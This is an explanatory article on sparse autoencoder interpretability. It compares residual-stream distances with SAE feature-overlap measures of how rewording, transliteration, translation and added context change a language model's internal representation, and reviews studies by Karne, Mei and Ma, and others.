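# Measuring how far a prompt change moves a language model's internal representation with sparse autoencoder features

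## Residual streams, sparse autoencoders and the two ways to measure a change

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token at each layer. These vectors are the model's internal representation of the text. Rewording a prompt without changing the request changes the vectors, as does adding a sentence in front of the prompt or changing its layout. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such models, have tried to measure how much the vectors change and to find out whether the size of the change is related to meaning.

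Researchers have mostly used two kinds of measure. The first is geometric and takes the distance between the model's internal vectors before and after the prompt change. The second uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds a vector from a few components, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. This measure is the degree to which the features in use before the change are still in use after it.

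Many features have a recognisable theme. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found one feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and another that responds to discussions of neuroscience. This gives some reason to hope that comparing features comes closer to comparing meanings than measuring a distance does. Most experiments on this question date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models with 70 million to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

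### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token position starts with an embedding, a vector that represents its token. Each layer then computes an output from the vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

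A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron works on each position separately. An edit elsewhere in the prompt can therefore reach a given position only through attention. In a decoder-only model, which generates text from left to right, attention at a position draws only on that token and the ones before it, so an edit can change measurements only at the edited position and later ones.

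Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole space, and the model's weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so a single coordinate of the vector has no meaning on its own. Rotation preserves distances and angles, so a geometric measure makes sense without any interpretation of the coordinates. Such a measure shows only how much the representation changed, not what changed. An SAE supplies a set of directions that people can try to interpret.

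### How an SAE turns a vector into a set of features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the standard form that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give, with simpler letters, they are

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

Here x is the residual-stream vector, E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constant vectors. Each row of E produces one number for one feature, called its pre-activation. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero, giving the list f(x) of activation values. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the decoder's output x̂ is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant.

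An SAE's width is the number of features in its dictionary, usually far more than the number of entries in x. Its L0 is the average number of features active at one token position. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used SAEs with a width of 16,384 and an L0 between 10 and 20. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token.

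SAEs are trained to keep both the squared difference between x and x̂ and the number of active features small, but for a given width and training method, a sparser SAE usually reconstructs x less well. The part it fails to reconstruct is the reconstruction error, r(x) = x − x̂, which can be substantial. Templeton and colleagues state that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features left up to 35% unexplained.

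The active set A(x) contains the features whose activation is above zero, and which features these are depends on the choice of σ:

- ReLU keeps every positive pre-activation and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a pre-activation only if it exceeds a threshold θ, which training sets separately for each feature.
- TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets all others to zero.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a toy model to argue for a threshold. When a feature's concept is absent from the text, its pre-activation tends to be low but not always negative, so ReLU produces false positives. Lowering the constant b would remove them but also shrink the activation whenever the concept is present. JumpReLU instead sets values below the threshold to zero without changing the rest.

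The three functions also differ in how a feature enters or leaves the active set. Under ReLU, a feature's activation rises continuously from zero. Under JumpReLU, it jumps from zero to at least the threshold value, even if the pre-activation moved only slightly to cross the threshold. Under TopK, which fixes the number of active features, a feature can drop out even though its own pre-activation hasn't changed, because another feature's pre-activation has risen above it.

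Some researchers add their own cutoff. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026), an earlier and smaller study, counted a feature as active above 0.1 instead of above zero. This may make no difference with JumpReLU. Karne later listed the learned thresholds for one layer, and the smallest was about 201, so cutoffs of 0 and 0.1 would select the same features at that layer. The cutoff would matter more with ReLU, which allows very weak activations.

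### Distance, overlap and how they connect

Write x for the vector that the original prompt produces at some layer and position, and x′ for the vector from the changed prompt at the same layer and the matching position. The displacement is x′ − x. There are three usual ways to express its size, all of them versions of a residual distance:

- Euclidean distance: ‖x′ − x‖, the ordinary length of the difference.
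- Relative distance: ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, the same length as a share of the original vector's length.
- Cosine distance: 1 − (x · x′) / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖), which depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

A drawback of Euclidean distance is that its units are arbitrary. The typical length of the vectors differs between models and can differ between layers of one model. Many SAEs also rescale the vectors before encoding them. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) compares 27 SAEs and lists some that use the vectors as they are, some that rescale them by statistics of a whole dataset, and some that rescale every token's vector to the same length. With an SAE of the last kind, doubling a vector would change none of the features, although the Euclidean distance between the original and the doubled vector equals the original's length.

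For the features, let A be the active set before the change and B the active set after it. The Jaccard overlap is the number of features active in both cases divided by the number active in either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap runs from 0 for two sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. The lost fraction is the share of A that switches off, |A \ B| / |A|, and the newly active fraction is the share of B that was off before, |B \ A| / |B|. Mei and Ma note that the overlap is undefined when both sets are empty, and that either fraction is undefined when the set in its denominator is empty.

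An exact equation connects the two kinds of measure. By definition x = Df(x) + c + r(x), and the same holds for x′. Subtracting one from the other removes the constant c and leaves

x′ − x = D(f(x′) − f(x)) + (r(x′) − r(x))

A displacement equals the decoded change in the features plus the change in the reconstruction error. This holds for any SAE, however poor. Jaccard overlap depends only on which entries of f are above zero, so it ignores their sizes and the change in reconstruction error.

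### A worked example with three features

Consider a stream with three dimensions and an SAE with three features whose directions are orthonormal (perpendicular to one another and of length 1). The encoder picks out the three coordinates, both constants are zero, and every feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. The original vector is (5, 1.1, 0), so features 1 and 2 are active. The table lists three vectors that a changed prompt might produce.

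| New vector | Euclidean distance | Relative distance | Cosine distance | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0.9, 0) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0007 | 1/2 |
| (10, 1.1, 0) | 5 | 0.98 | 0.006 | 1 |
| (5, 1.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.015 | 1 |

Going from 1.1 to 0.9 takes feature 2 below its threshold, which removes half of the active set even though the vector hardly moves. This discrepancy arises because, in the equation above, the decoded features change by (0, −1.1, 0) and the reconstruction error changes by (0, 0.9, 0), so the two changes nearly cancel. If the values were 1.001 and 0.999 instead, the distance would shrink to 0.002, but the overlap would still be 1/2.

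Increasing the first coordinate from 5 to 10 is a move 25 times as long, but the overlap stays at 1 because feature 1 is active both before and after. The move to (5, 1.1, 0.9) changes neither which features are active nor their activation values. The whole displacement becomes part of the reconstruction error, since 0.9 is too small to activate feature 3.

So neither measure determines the other, since a long displacement can leave the active set intact and a tiny one can halve it. Euclidean and cosine distance can also rank moves differently. The move to (10, 1.1, 0) is the largest of the three by Euclidean distance, but the move to (5, 1.1, 0.9) is the largest by cosine distance.

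In practice, a non-negligible minority of active features are this close to their thresholds. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, Karne found that the median active feature had an activation 1.67 times its threshold and that 11.6% of active features were within 10% of it. With about 22 active features per text, a small push could switch off two or three. This count excludes features just below their thresholds, which a small push could switch on. A real dictionary also differs from the example in having more features than the stream has dimensions. The feature directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, and a displacement along one also shifts the pre-activations of others.

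### What an overlap figure amounts to

Jaccard overlap is a harsher score than it looks. Suppose both active sets contain n features and share s of them. The union then has 2n − s members, so J = s / (2n − s). Solving for the share of the original features that survive gives

s / n = 2J / (1 + J)

When the two sets of active features are the same size, an overlap J of 1/2 means that two thirds of the features stayed active, and an overlap of 1/3 means that half did. The lost and newly active fractions are then both (1 − J) / (1 + J).

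When the sizes differ the formula no longer holds, and one overlap can stand for quite different events. With L for the lost fraction and N for the newly active fraction, the general relation is

1/J = 1/(1 − L) + 1/(1 − N) − 1

A change that adds 15 features to a set of 15 and removes none has L = 0, N = 1/2 and an overlap of 1/2. Replacing a third of the set with the same number of new features also gives an overlap of 1/2, even though a third of the original features are gone. It therefore helps when a study reports L and N as well as the overlap. Putting a mean overlap into 2J/(1 + J) slightly overstates the mean share that survived, because the curve bends downwards.

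An overlap also needs a baseline, and pure chance is the wrong one because even unrelated texts would look alike against it. Two sets of 15 features drawn at random from a dictionary of 16,384 share an average of 15 × 15 / 16,384 ≈ 0.014 features. Their union has almost 30 members, so the expected overlap is about 0.0005. Karne measured an average overlap of 0.13 between sentences with unrelated content, more than 250 times the chance figure.

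The random draw goes wrong because it treats all features as equally likely to be active. If feature i is active at a fraction pᵢ of all positions, two independent positions share Σpᵢ² features on average, and a few common features can dominate that sum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 0.06% of the features in an SAE with 131,000 features, or at most about 80, were active on more than 10% of tokens. But 80 features that are each active at a tenth of all positions would contribute 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 shared features, nearly sixty times what the random draw predicts. This illustrates the possible size of the effect and is not an estimate for Karne's SAEs, which were different. The nominal width also overstates the number of candidate features. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

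Two texts can also share properties other than content. They may have the same language and length, and if both end in a full stop, the token at the measured position is the same. Their overlap or distance is therefore best compared with a matched baseline, which is the same measure taken between texts that share these surface properties but have unrelated content. An overlap of 0.4 between two paraphrases is evidence of shared meaning only to the extent that it exceeds this baseline.

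### Layer, position and alignment

The formulas leave some choices open, including which layer to measure. Templeton and colleagues worked at the middle of the model, partly because they expected abstract features there, while Karne measured at every layer. An SAE's dictionary is specific to the layer it was trained on, so feature 500 at one layer has no particular relation to feature 500 at the next. Researchers therefore compute overlaps within a layer and compare only the resulting scores across layers.

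Measuring a change also requires choosing a token position. Many studies use the last token of the text, which in a decoder-only model is the only position whose vector can depend on the entire prompt. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) instead pools several positions to get a single representation for words that span several tokens. It averages the vectors for cosine similarity and takes the union of the tokens' active sets for the features. Adding a token can enlarge the union but never shrink it, so the size of a word's set depends partly on how the word is split into tokens.

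The choice of how to combine readings across token positions can determine whether a result appears at all. When Karne compared whole sentences, taking the maximum over positions gave overlaps near 1.0, and averaging over positions gave values that varied erratically from layer to layer. Only the last-token reading separated related sentences cleanly from their baselines, so Karne adopted it. This is sensible, but it means Karne chose the method partly because it gave the clearest result.

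Inserting words into a prompt makes it harder to match its tokens with those of the original. One of Mei and Ma's prompts is "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert at the downtown theater." One variant puts an irrelevant sentence about an office window before it. The fifth token is then a different word in each version, and comparing the two would mostly measure that difference. Mei and Ma instead recorded which characters of the prompt made up a phrase that every variant preserves, and used the last token of that phrase, wherever it appeared.

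This works for text added before the prompt but not for text added after it, because in a decoder-only model a position's vector doesn't depend on later tokens. Appending a sentence to a question, whether "Thank you" or "Ignore the question above", gives a displacement of zero and an overlap of 1 at every token of the question and at every layer, apart from rounding error. The effect of a suffix has to be measured at the suffix or later, where the original prompt may have no matching token.

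Positions are harder still to match when a prompt is reworded. Karne gave the people who checked the paraphrases an example pairing the original "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday" with the paraphrase "On Tuesday, the committee approved the budget by vote." The original ends on the day and the paraphrase on the manner of the decision. The last positions match because both end their sentences, but the words leading up to them differ, and some of the displacement between them will come from this alone.

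### What "meaning-preserving" requires

The formulas for distance and overlap don't account for meaning. Replacing "approve" with "reject" in the committee sentence changes one word and reverses the claim, while the paraphrase keeps the claim but changes most of the word order. Either measure can be computed for both pairs, but its value alone doesn't show which pair is equivalent and which is contradictory. Even the equivalent pair need not have a distance of zero, because the residual stream also carries whatever the later layers use to predict the next word, which depends on phrasing and language as well as content.

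Karne gives a usable standard for sentences that state something. Two sentences have the same meaning if they make the same factual claim, so that a reader of either would understand the same thing. A paraphrase may change the wording, word order or style. It changes the meaning if it flips a negation, changes a number or name, changes the tense in a relevant way, replaces "may" with "must", reverses a comparison, swaps the subject and object, or otherwise adds to the claim, weakens it or leaves part of it out.

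People have to apply the standard, because an automatic score is not a safe replacement for their judgment. Karne's paraphrases had first passed a filter that compared sentence embeddings, vectors from a separate model designed to place sentences with similar meanings close together. Native speakers still rejected 11 of the 300 English paraphrases and 74 of the 300 Serbian ones for a change in meaning. The speakers did not always agree with each other. On the Serbian sentences that two of them checked, they agreed in 77% of cases on whether to accept the paraphrase, judging naturalness as well as meaning. But their judgments don't depend on the vectors under study. If a researcher took low overlap as evidence that the meaning had changed, no test could disprove the claim that overlap tracks meaning.

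The standard also has to fit the kind of text. With prompts, people usually want to hold the request constant, which is a looser requirement than holding every claim constant. The sentence about the office window adds a claim, so under Karne's rules the prompt no longer means the same, even though the user's request is unchanged. Other edits meet neither requirement. One of the small word substitutions in Mei and Ma's study turns "Maya bought two tickets" into "Olivia bought two tickets". If the next line of the prompt asked who bought the tickets, the right answer would be different. The overlap between those two prompts therefore measures the response to a small change of meaning, not to rewording.

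## The same sentence reworded, transliterated and translated

Karne tried to keep a sentence's factual claim fixed while changing its script, wording and language, first one at a time and then all at once. Karne started with 300 English sentences from FLORES+, a collection of sentences with professional translations into many languages. About a third each came from news reports, children's educational books and travel guides. The Russian and Serbian versions also came from FLORES+.

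Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a paraphrase of each English sentence and translated it into Russian and Serbian, and native speakers replaced the paraphrases they rejected. Karne paired each sentence with an unrelated one in the same language and script, within three words of its length. Each sentence, paraphrase and unrelated sentence appears in English, Russian, and Serbian in two scripts, for a total of 3,600 texts. Karne ran them all through Gemma-3-27B and recorded the active set at the last token of each text, at all 62 layers.

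### Why Serbian separates script from everything else

Serbian speakers write their language in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A simple program can convert one into the other and back without losing anything, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in script. But the model receives very different input. In the earlier and smaller study, Karne noted that the two versions share no tokens.

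Most other ways of changing the script change something else too. For example, a model has probably seen Hindi in Latin letters much less often than Hindi in its own script. Both Serbian scripts are in everyday use, so neither version is artificial.

The Cyrillic versions were about five tokens longer on average, which might by itself have changed which features were active. Karne checked this by correlating the difference in token count with the overlap across the 300 sentences. The correlation was −0.17, so differences in token count account for only about 3% of the variation in overlap.

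### Four overlaps and their baselines

The overlaps in the table are averages over all sentences and layers. The values in the last column come from applying 2J/(1 + J) to Karne's figures, so they are approximate.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard overlap | Share of features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English original and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
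| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| All three | English original and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| All three, and the content | English original and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 23% |

The last two rows matter most. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share almost no surface form apart from digits and punctuation, yet more than half of the features stay active. With an unrelated Russian sentence, fewer than a quarter do, so something about the content must account for the difference.

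The 0.13 is a matched baseline only for the comparison between English and Russian. Unrelated sentences in the same language overlap more. In the earlier study, which used 30 sentences and wider SAEs, Karne measured an average overlap of 0.28 between unrelated sentences in the same language and script, and 0.19 between unrelated Serbian and English sentences. Paraphrases in the same language and script averaged 0.54. The 0.63 for English paraphrases in the larger study is therefore less impressive than it looks next to 0.13. Karne gives no unrelated baseline for the English paraphrases, only the maximum of 1.0, which is any text's overlap with itself.

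Karne's baselines for script and language are also odd. The script baseline pairs a Serbian sentence with an unrelated Russian one, both in Cyrillic, and the language baseline pairs a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic with an unrelated Serbian one in Latin letters. The sentences in each baseline share only the property that the main comparison varies, so the two baselines would have to be swapped to match their comparisons.

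Transliteration is a fixed operation, but a paraphrase can stay close to the original or move far from it, so these scores don't establish that script affects the model's representation less than wording does. Bolder paraphrases would presumably have scored below 0.63. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, and the overlap between Serbian and a more distant language such as Chinese might be lower than 0.50.

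### Depth, dictionaries and models

The overlap varies widely between layers, which the averages do not show. When script, language and wording all differ, the overlap falls in the first layer or two, rises to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, then declines towards the output. The overlap between scripts stays high until shortly before the output, the overlap between languages falls through the second half of the model, and the overlap between English paraphrases is roughly flat.

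*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also found a rise towards the middle layers when comparing activation vectors directly, without an SAE. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, while randomly paired sentences had a similarity of zero at every layer. Plausibly, the early layers mostly process the particular words, and the middle layers combine them into something closer to the sentence's content. Late layers may then specialise in predicting the next token. Karne mentions this possibility about late layers but calls the evidence suggestive, because the baselines for script and language don't show the same late decline.

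Karne repeated the measurements with other SAEs and models. SAEs with about 262,000 features instead of 16,384 lowered all the overlaps by a similar amount, and SAEs with a higher L0 didn't change the order of the four comparisons. Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-3-12B gave broadly similar results. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with differently trained SAEs, the overlaps were lower, and the average for script was 0.48 instead of 0.73. Karne says the order held there too, but the wording overlap stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, so the script average was at most 0.08 higher. The pattern seems fairly robust, but a figure such as 0.39 applies only to one model and one set of SAEs.

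Averaging over token positions also kept the four comparisons in the same order, but separated them less cleanly from their baselines than the last-token reading that Karne adopted. The last-token reading may have its own bias. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) argues that training shapes the final layer's vector at each position to predict the next token, not to summarise the text so far. In one of its examples, a sentence about a merger and one about a hospital patient both lead up to the word "done", so the vectors just before that word could be similar even though the sentences have little in common. Karne's texts usually end in a full stop, where the next token begins whatever follows. Knowing a sentence's topic helps predict that token, perhaps more than knowing its exact claim.

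### Features with content labels that miss the same content in Serbian

Karne's second experiment tested individual features. It used labels from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, where a language model writes a short label for each feature after reading the texts on which it was most active. Karne took the features that were active for both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, then kept those whose labels named some content rather than a language, script or format. If such a label is accurate, the feature should also be active for the same sentence in Serbian. Karne counted a miss each time it wasn't.

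| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for the two Serbian versions was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The gap was wider in the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B. At the deepest layer Karne tested in that model, the miss rate was 53.8% for the Serbian versions, about nine times the 5.9% rate for English paraphrases. The features do respond to some kind of content, since in Gemma-3-27B they were inactive for 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences.

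The comparison with English is somewhat unfair to Serbian because Karne selected features that were active on the English original, which the English paraphrase closely resembles. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts avoids this bias because neither was used to select the features. At layer 16, their miss rates are almost equal. By layer 53, the rate for Cyrillic is 1.35 times the rate for Latin letters (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48).

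The words and meaning are identical in the two scripts, so the difference can only come from the alphabet and how the model processes it. Karne suggests that the cause is how much text in each script the model saw during training. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, and by one estimate about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin letters. This explanation fits the results, but Karne did not test it. If it is right, low overlap can simply mean that the model has seen less text in that form.

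A feature can also miss a sentence without any loss of meaning. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active for the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not for the Cyrillic one. The label captured only part of what activates that feature. Karne adds that when a feature misses, a more general one may become active in its place. A miss rate can't detect this because it is measured one feature at a time.

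### Why romanised text gave a different result

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Karne on script. They converted Hindi, Russian, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and compared the features for the native and romanised text. The overlap was typically below 0.3, whereas Karne found 0.73 between the Serbian scripts. The overlap with English was close to zero.

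Most of the disagreement probably comes from which features they counted. Karne counted every feature active at the last token of a sentence. Verma and colleagues first selected features associated with particular languages. For each feature, they calculated the fraction of tokens in each language on which it was active, rescaled these fractions to sum to 1, and computed the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

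where pₖ is the rescaled fraction for language k. A feature active in only one language has an entropy of zero. A feature equally active in all eleven languages of the romanisation experiment has the maximum, log 11 ≈ 2.4. Verma and colleagues kept features with low entropy, and only those active in at least 98% of the examples in some language.

A feature for Olympic athletes would fail both conditions, because it is inactive for most sentences and active for sports news in many languages. The procedure thus filters out features that respond to the same content in different languages, which are the features Karne's comparison between English and Russian depends on. The remaining features are active for nearly any text in a language, so it isn't surprising that they depend on the alphabet.

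Verma and colleagues also used smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and SAEs trained on the multilayer perceptrons instead of the residual stream. They compared feature sets for whole collections of text, not sentence by sentence. Karne objects that romanised text is rare in training, so romanising a sentence changes how familiar it is to the model as well as its script. Romanising can also lose information. For example, writing Chinese in Latin letters without tone marks gives many different words the same spelling.

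Verma and colleagues partly address the concern about familiarity by showing that their larger models can translate romanised text fairly well. But if the models still recover the meaning, low overlap among these features isn't evidence that the meaning has changed.

Another of their experiments shuffled the order of the words within each sentence. Shuffling destroys much of a sentence's meaning, while romanisation mostly preserves it, yet shuffling changed the selected features less. The overlap after shuffling was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts.

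### Meaning or topic?

Karne concludes from the overlap between English and Russian that SAE features "appear to encode abstract meaning". The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that many features encode what a sentence is about. The unrelated sentences differ from the originals in topic, people and places, as well as in what they assert. A feature for athletes would be active for an English report about a skier and for its Russian paraphrase, but not for an unrelated sentence about a bridge. It would raise the 0.39 without changing the 0.13, even if it carried no information about whether the skier won. Many of the labels in Karne's examples describe subject matter in this way, such as "Olympic athletes", "political leaders", "diseases and conditions" and "tourism".

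To separate topic from claim, researchers need pairs of sentences with nearly the same wording but different meanings. Karne used no such baseline for the wording comparison, reasoning that two texts can't share the same wording and differ in meaning. This is true of identical wording, but replacing "approve" with "reject" in the committee sentence changes the meaning while keeping nearly all the wording, and Karne's instructions to the native speakers list the result as a false paraphrase. Karne did not measure the overlap for pairs like this. Such a pair should score lower than the original and a true paraphrase if overlap tracks the claim, and higher if overlap mostly tracks topic and wording.

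No published study appears to have made this comparison with active sets. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tests whether single features stay active when a sentence is paraphrased. It has a similar gap because its negative control is a paraphrase of a different sentence.

The closest experiment, in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025), compares activation vectors. It began with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". One variant, "The author saved the lawyer", has the same words and grammar but swaps the roles. Another, "The author was saved by the lawyer", keeps the roles but changes the grammar. The experiment measured cosine similarity in four models, using the vector at the final full stop in three of them and at a special summary token in the fourth. Similarity reflected the grammar rather than who saved whom.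 People who rated the same pairs took the roles into account.

This result is a reason for caution about overall similarity, but it doesn't prove that the models ignore roles. Denning and colleagues found that some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) distinguished the roles reliably. The models they tested are also fairly old and have at most 8 billion parameters. An SAE might pick out a difference that cosine similarity hides.

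An SAE can pick out such a difference when it is a negation. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". It identifies a single SAE feature in each of three models that responds selectively to negated text. Adding the feature's direction to the residual stream during translation could insert a negation into the output, and subtracting it could remove one, in several languages. So the models do represent the reversal of a claim, and one feature can be enough to control it.

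However, one feature barely affects Jaccard overlap. Suppose a sentence has 22 active features and its negation has the same 22 plus one for negation. The overlap would be 22/23, or about 0.96, while Karne's faithful English paraphrases averaged 0.63. Nguyen and colleagues looked for features that control negation and chose this one by its activation at the verb, so other features may well change too, particularly by the end of the sentence. Mei and Ma offer a hint in the same direction, since their small prompt edits, some of which change the meaning, altered the active set less than added context did.

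Nguyen and colleagues also made and released negated versions of 216 sentences from FLORES-200, the predecessor of the collection that Karne used. For a direct test, researchers could compare the overlap between each sentence and its negation with the overlap between the same sentence and a paraphrase.

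## An unchanged request with context or formatting around it

Unlike Karne, who changed the sentences themselves, Mei and Ma left most of each prompt unchanged and mainly altered what surrounded it. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write 1,000 English prompts of 5 to 30 words in 12 content categories, then altered each prompt in six ways, with 15 variants for each. They ran the prompts through eight models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters and recorded the active sets of 27 SAEs. They always measured at the last token of a phrase that every variant preserves.

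The examples in the table all start from the prompt about Maya's concert tickets, but the figures are averages over all prompts and SAEs.

| Kind of change | Example | Mean Jaccard overlap | Lost fraction | Newly active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | "The office window was closed before lunch." in front | 0.383 | 46.9% | 46.2% |
| Distractor context | "Ignore the unrelated note that the answer may involve bicycles." in front | 0.361 | 48.7% | 49.0% |
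| Metalinguistic wrapper (an instruction about how to respond) | "Restate and answer this same request:" in front | 0.394 | 45.1% | 45.3% |
| Format wrapper (a label or structured layout) | "Prompt:" in front | 0.381 | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| Punctuation | A comma after "tickets" | 0.692 | 18.7% | 19.8% |
| Word substitution | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 0.776 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Adding context or wrappers replaced almost half of the active features. The lost and newly active fractions are nearly equal in every row, which suggests that the number of active features stayed about the same. The lost fraction would be close to zero if the features for the original phrase had stayed active and the extra sentence had only added a few more.

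These overlaps are close to the 0.39 that Karne found between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The match may be a coincidence, because the models, SAEs and token positions were different. The similarity is still striking because here the two versions share the measured token and the phrase leading up to it. Mei and Ma give no matched baseline, such as the overlap between unrelated prompts that contain the same phrase, so it is unclear how much of the remaining overlap comes from the phrase alone.

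Other additions raise the same issue. Even adding an adjective before a noun can switch off some of the noun's features. Experiments on optimised prompts need meaningless padding as a control.

### Why replacing "Maya" with "Olivia" changes so little

Overlap does not seem to measure how well a prompt's meaning survives a change. Word substitution has the highest overlap in the table, even though replacing "Maya" with "Olivia" changes who bought the tickets. The lost fraction is more than three times as high for format wrappers, such as putting "Prompt:" in front of the sentence, which leaves the buyer the same.

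Part of the explanation is where Mei and Ma measured. One variant removes the name "Maya", so the preserved phrase can't include it, and the measured token comes later, possibly as late as "theater", eleven words on. The effect of a small edit fades over such a distance. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a typo rotated the vector at its own position by 43° to 56° on average, but that the rotation fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. The effect of a different name probably fades similarly. At "Olivia" itself, the overlap would presumably have been much lower.

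In other prompts, the substituted word may have come after the measured token. The overlap would then be exactly 1, because a later word can't affect an earlier token's representation in a decoder-only model. Mei and Ma do not report how often this happened.

Distance can't be the whole explanation. The added sentence about the office window ends just before "Maya", so it is further from the measured token than the substituted name, yet added context changed the active set far more. The amount of new text is a likelier reason. A substitution changes a word or two, while added context adds a whole sentence, and attention at the measured position can draw on every token of it. When Mei and Ma increased the irrelevant context from 4 tokens to 48, the feature changes generally grew. They did not match the six kinds of change for length, so it is unknown whether adding one word would matter more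 than substituting one.

Reading the same token each time also affects every row of the table. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the residual-stream vector at a position is often very similar to the vector its token produces alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidate features depended strongly on particular tokens. Such features may stay active whatever comes earlier in the prompt, which would raise the overlap for all six changes. This doesn't explain the differences between the changes, but it is a reason not to read 0.776 as the share of meaning that was preserved.

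A better test would measure the change where the name matters, for example after the question "Who bought the tickets?" The model could store the name at the name's own position and use attention to retrieve it only when a later prediction depends on it. Another option is to measure a whole span that includes the changed word. The SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) encode the average activation over a stretch of text.

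### The redistribution sensitivity score

Average overlap measures how much of the active set changes, but not whether the same features change each time. Mei and Ma designed the redistribution sensitivity score (RSS) to find the features that change consistently. They calculate it separately for each prompt, SAE and kind of prompt change.

For one feature, let a₀ be its activation on the original prompt and aᵥ its activation on variant v, both at the measured token. With n variants, the calculation has four steps:

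1. Compute the change δᵥ = aᵥ − a₀ for each variant, and average the absolute sizes to get h = (1/n) Σ|δᵥ|. Keep the 400 features with the largest h.
2. Count the variants in which the feature rises, n₊, and those in which it falls, n₋, ignoring changes of 0.00001 or less. Keep the feature only if its response rate r = (n₊ + n₋)/n is at least 0.8.
3. Compute how consistent the direction is, c = max(n₊, n₋)/(n₊ + n₋). Keep the feature only if c is also at least 0.8.
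4. Of the features that remain, select up to 20 with the largest h. The average of their h values is the MeanRSS.

With five variants, a feature passes only if it moves in the same direction in at least four of them. The table shows four invented features.

| Feature | Original activation | Change in each of five variants | h | r | c | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +4, +5, +3, +6, +4 | 4.4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
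| 2 | 12 | +9, −8, +10, −9, +8 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| 3 | 0 | 0, 0, +20, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 3 | −2, −3, −1, 0, −2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 | Yes |

Feature 2 changes most but in no consistent direction, and feature 3 responds to a single variant. Features 1 and 4 pass, so the MeanRSS is (4.4 + 1.6)/2 = 3.0.

Jaccard overlap summarizes the same numbers differently. Features 1, 2 and 4 are active in the original. The overlap with the original is 2/3 for the second variant, where feature 4 switches off, 3/4 for the third, where feature 3 switches on, and 1 for the others, which averages to about 0.88. Feature 3's single appearance lowers the average, but the rise in feature 1 doesn't affect it.

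In the main experiment, five procedures each produced three of the 15 variants. Mei and Ma averaged the changes within each procedure before counting directions, so a feature had to respond to at least four of the five procedures.

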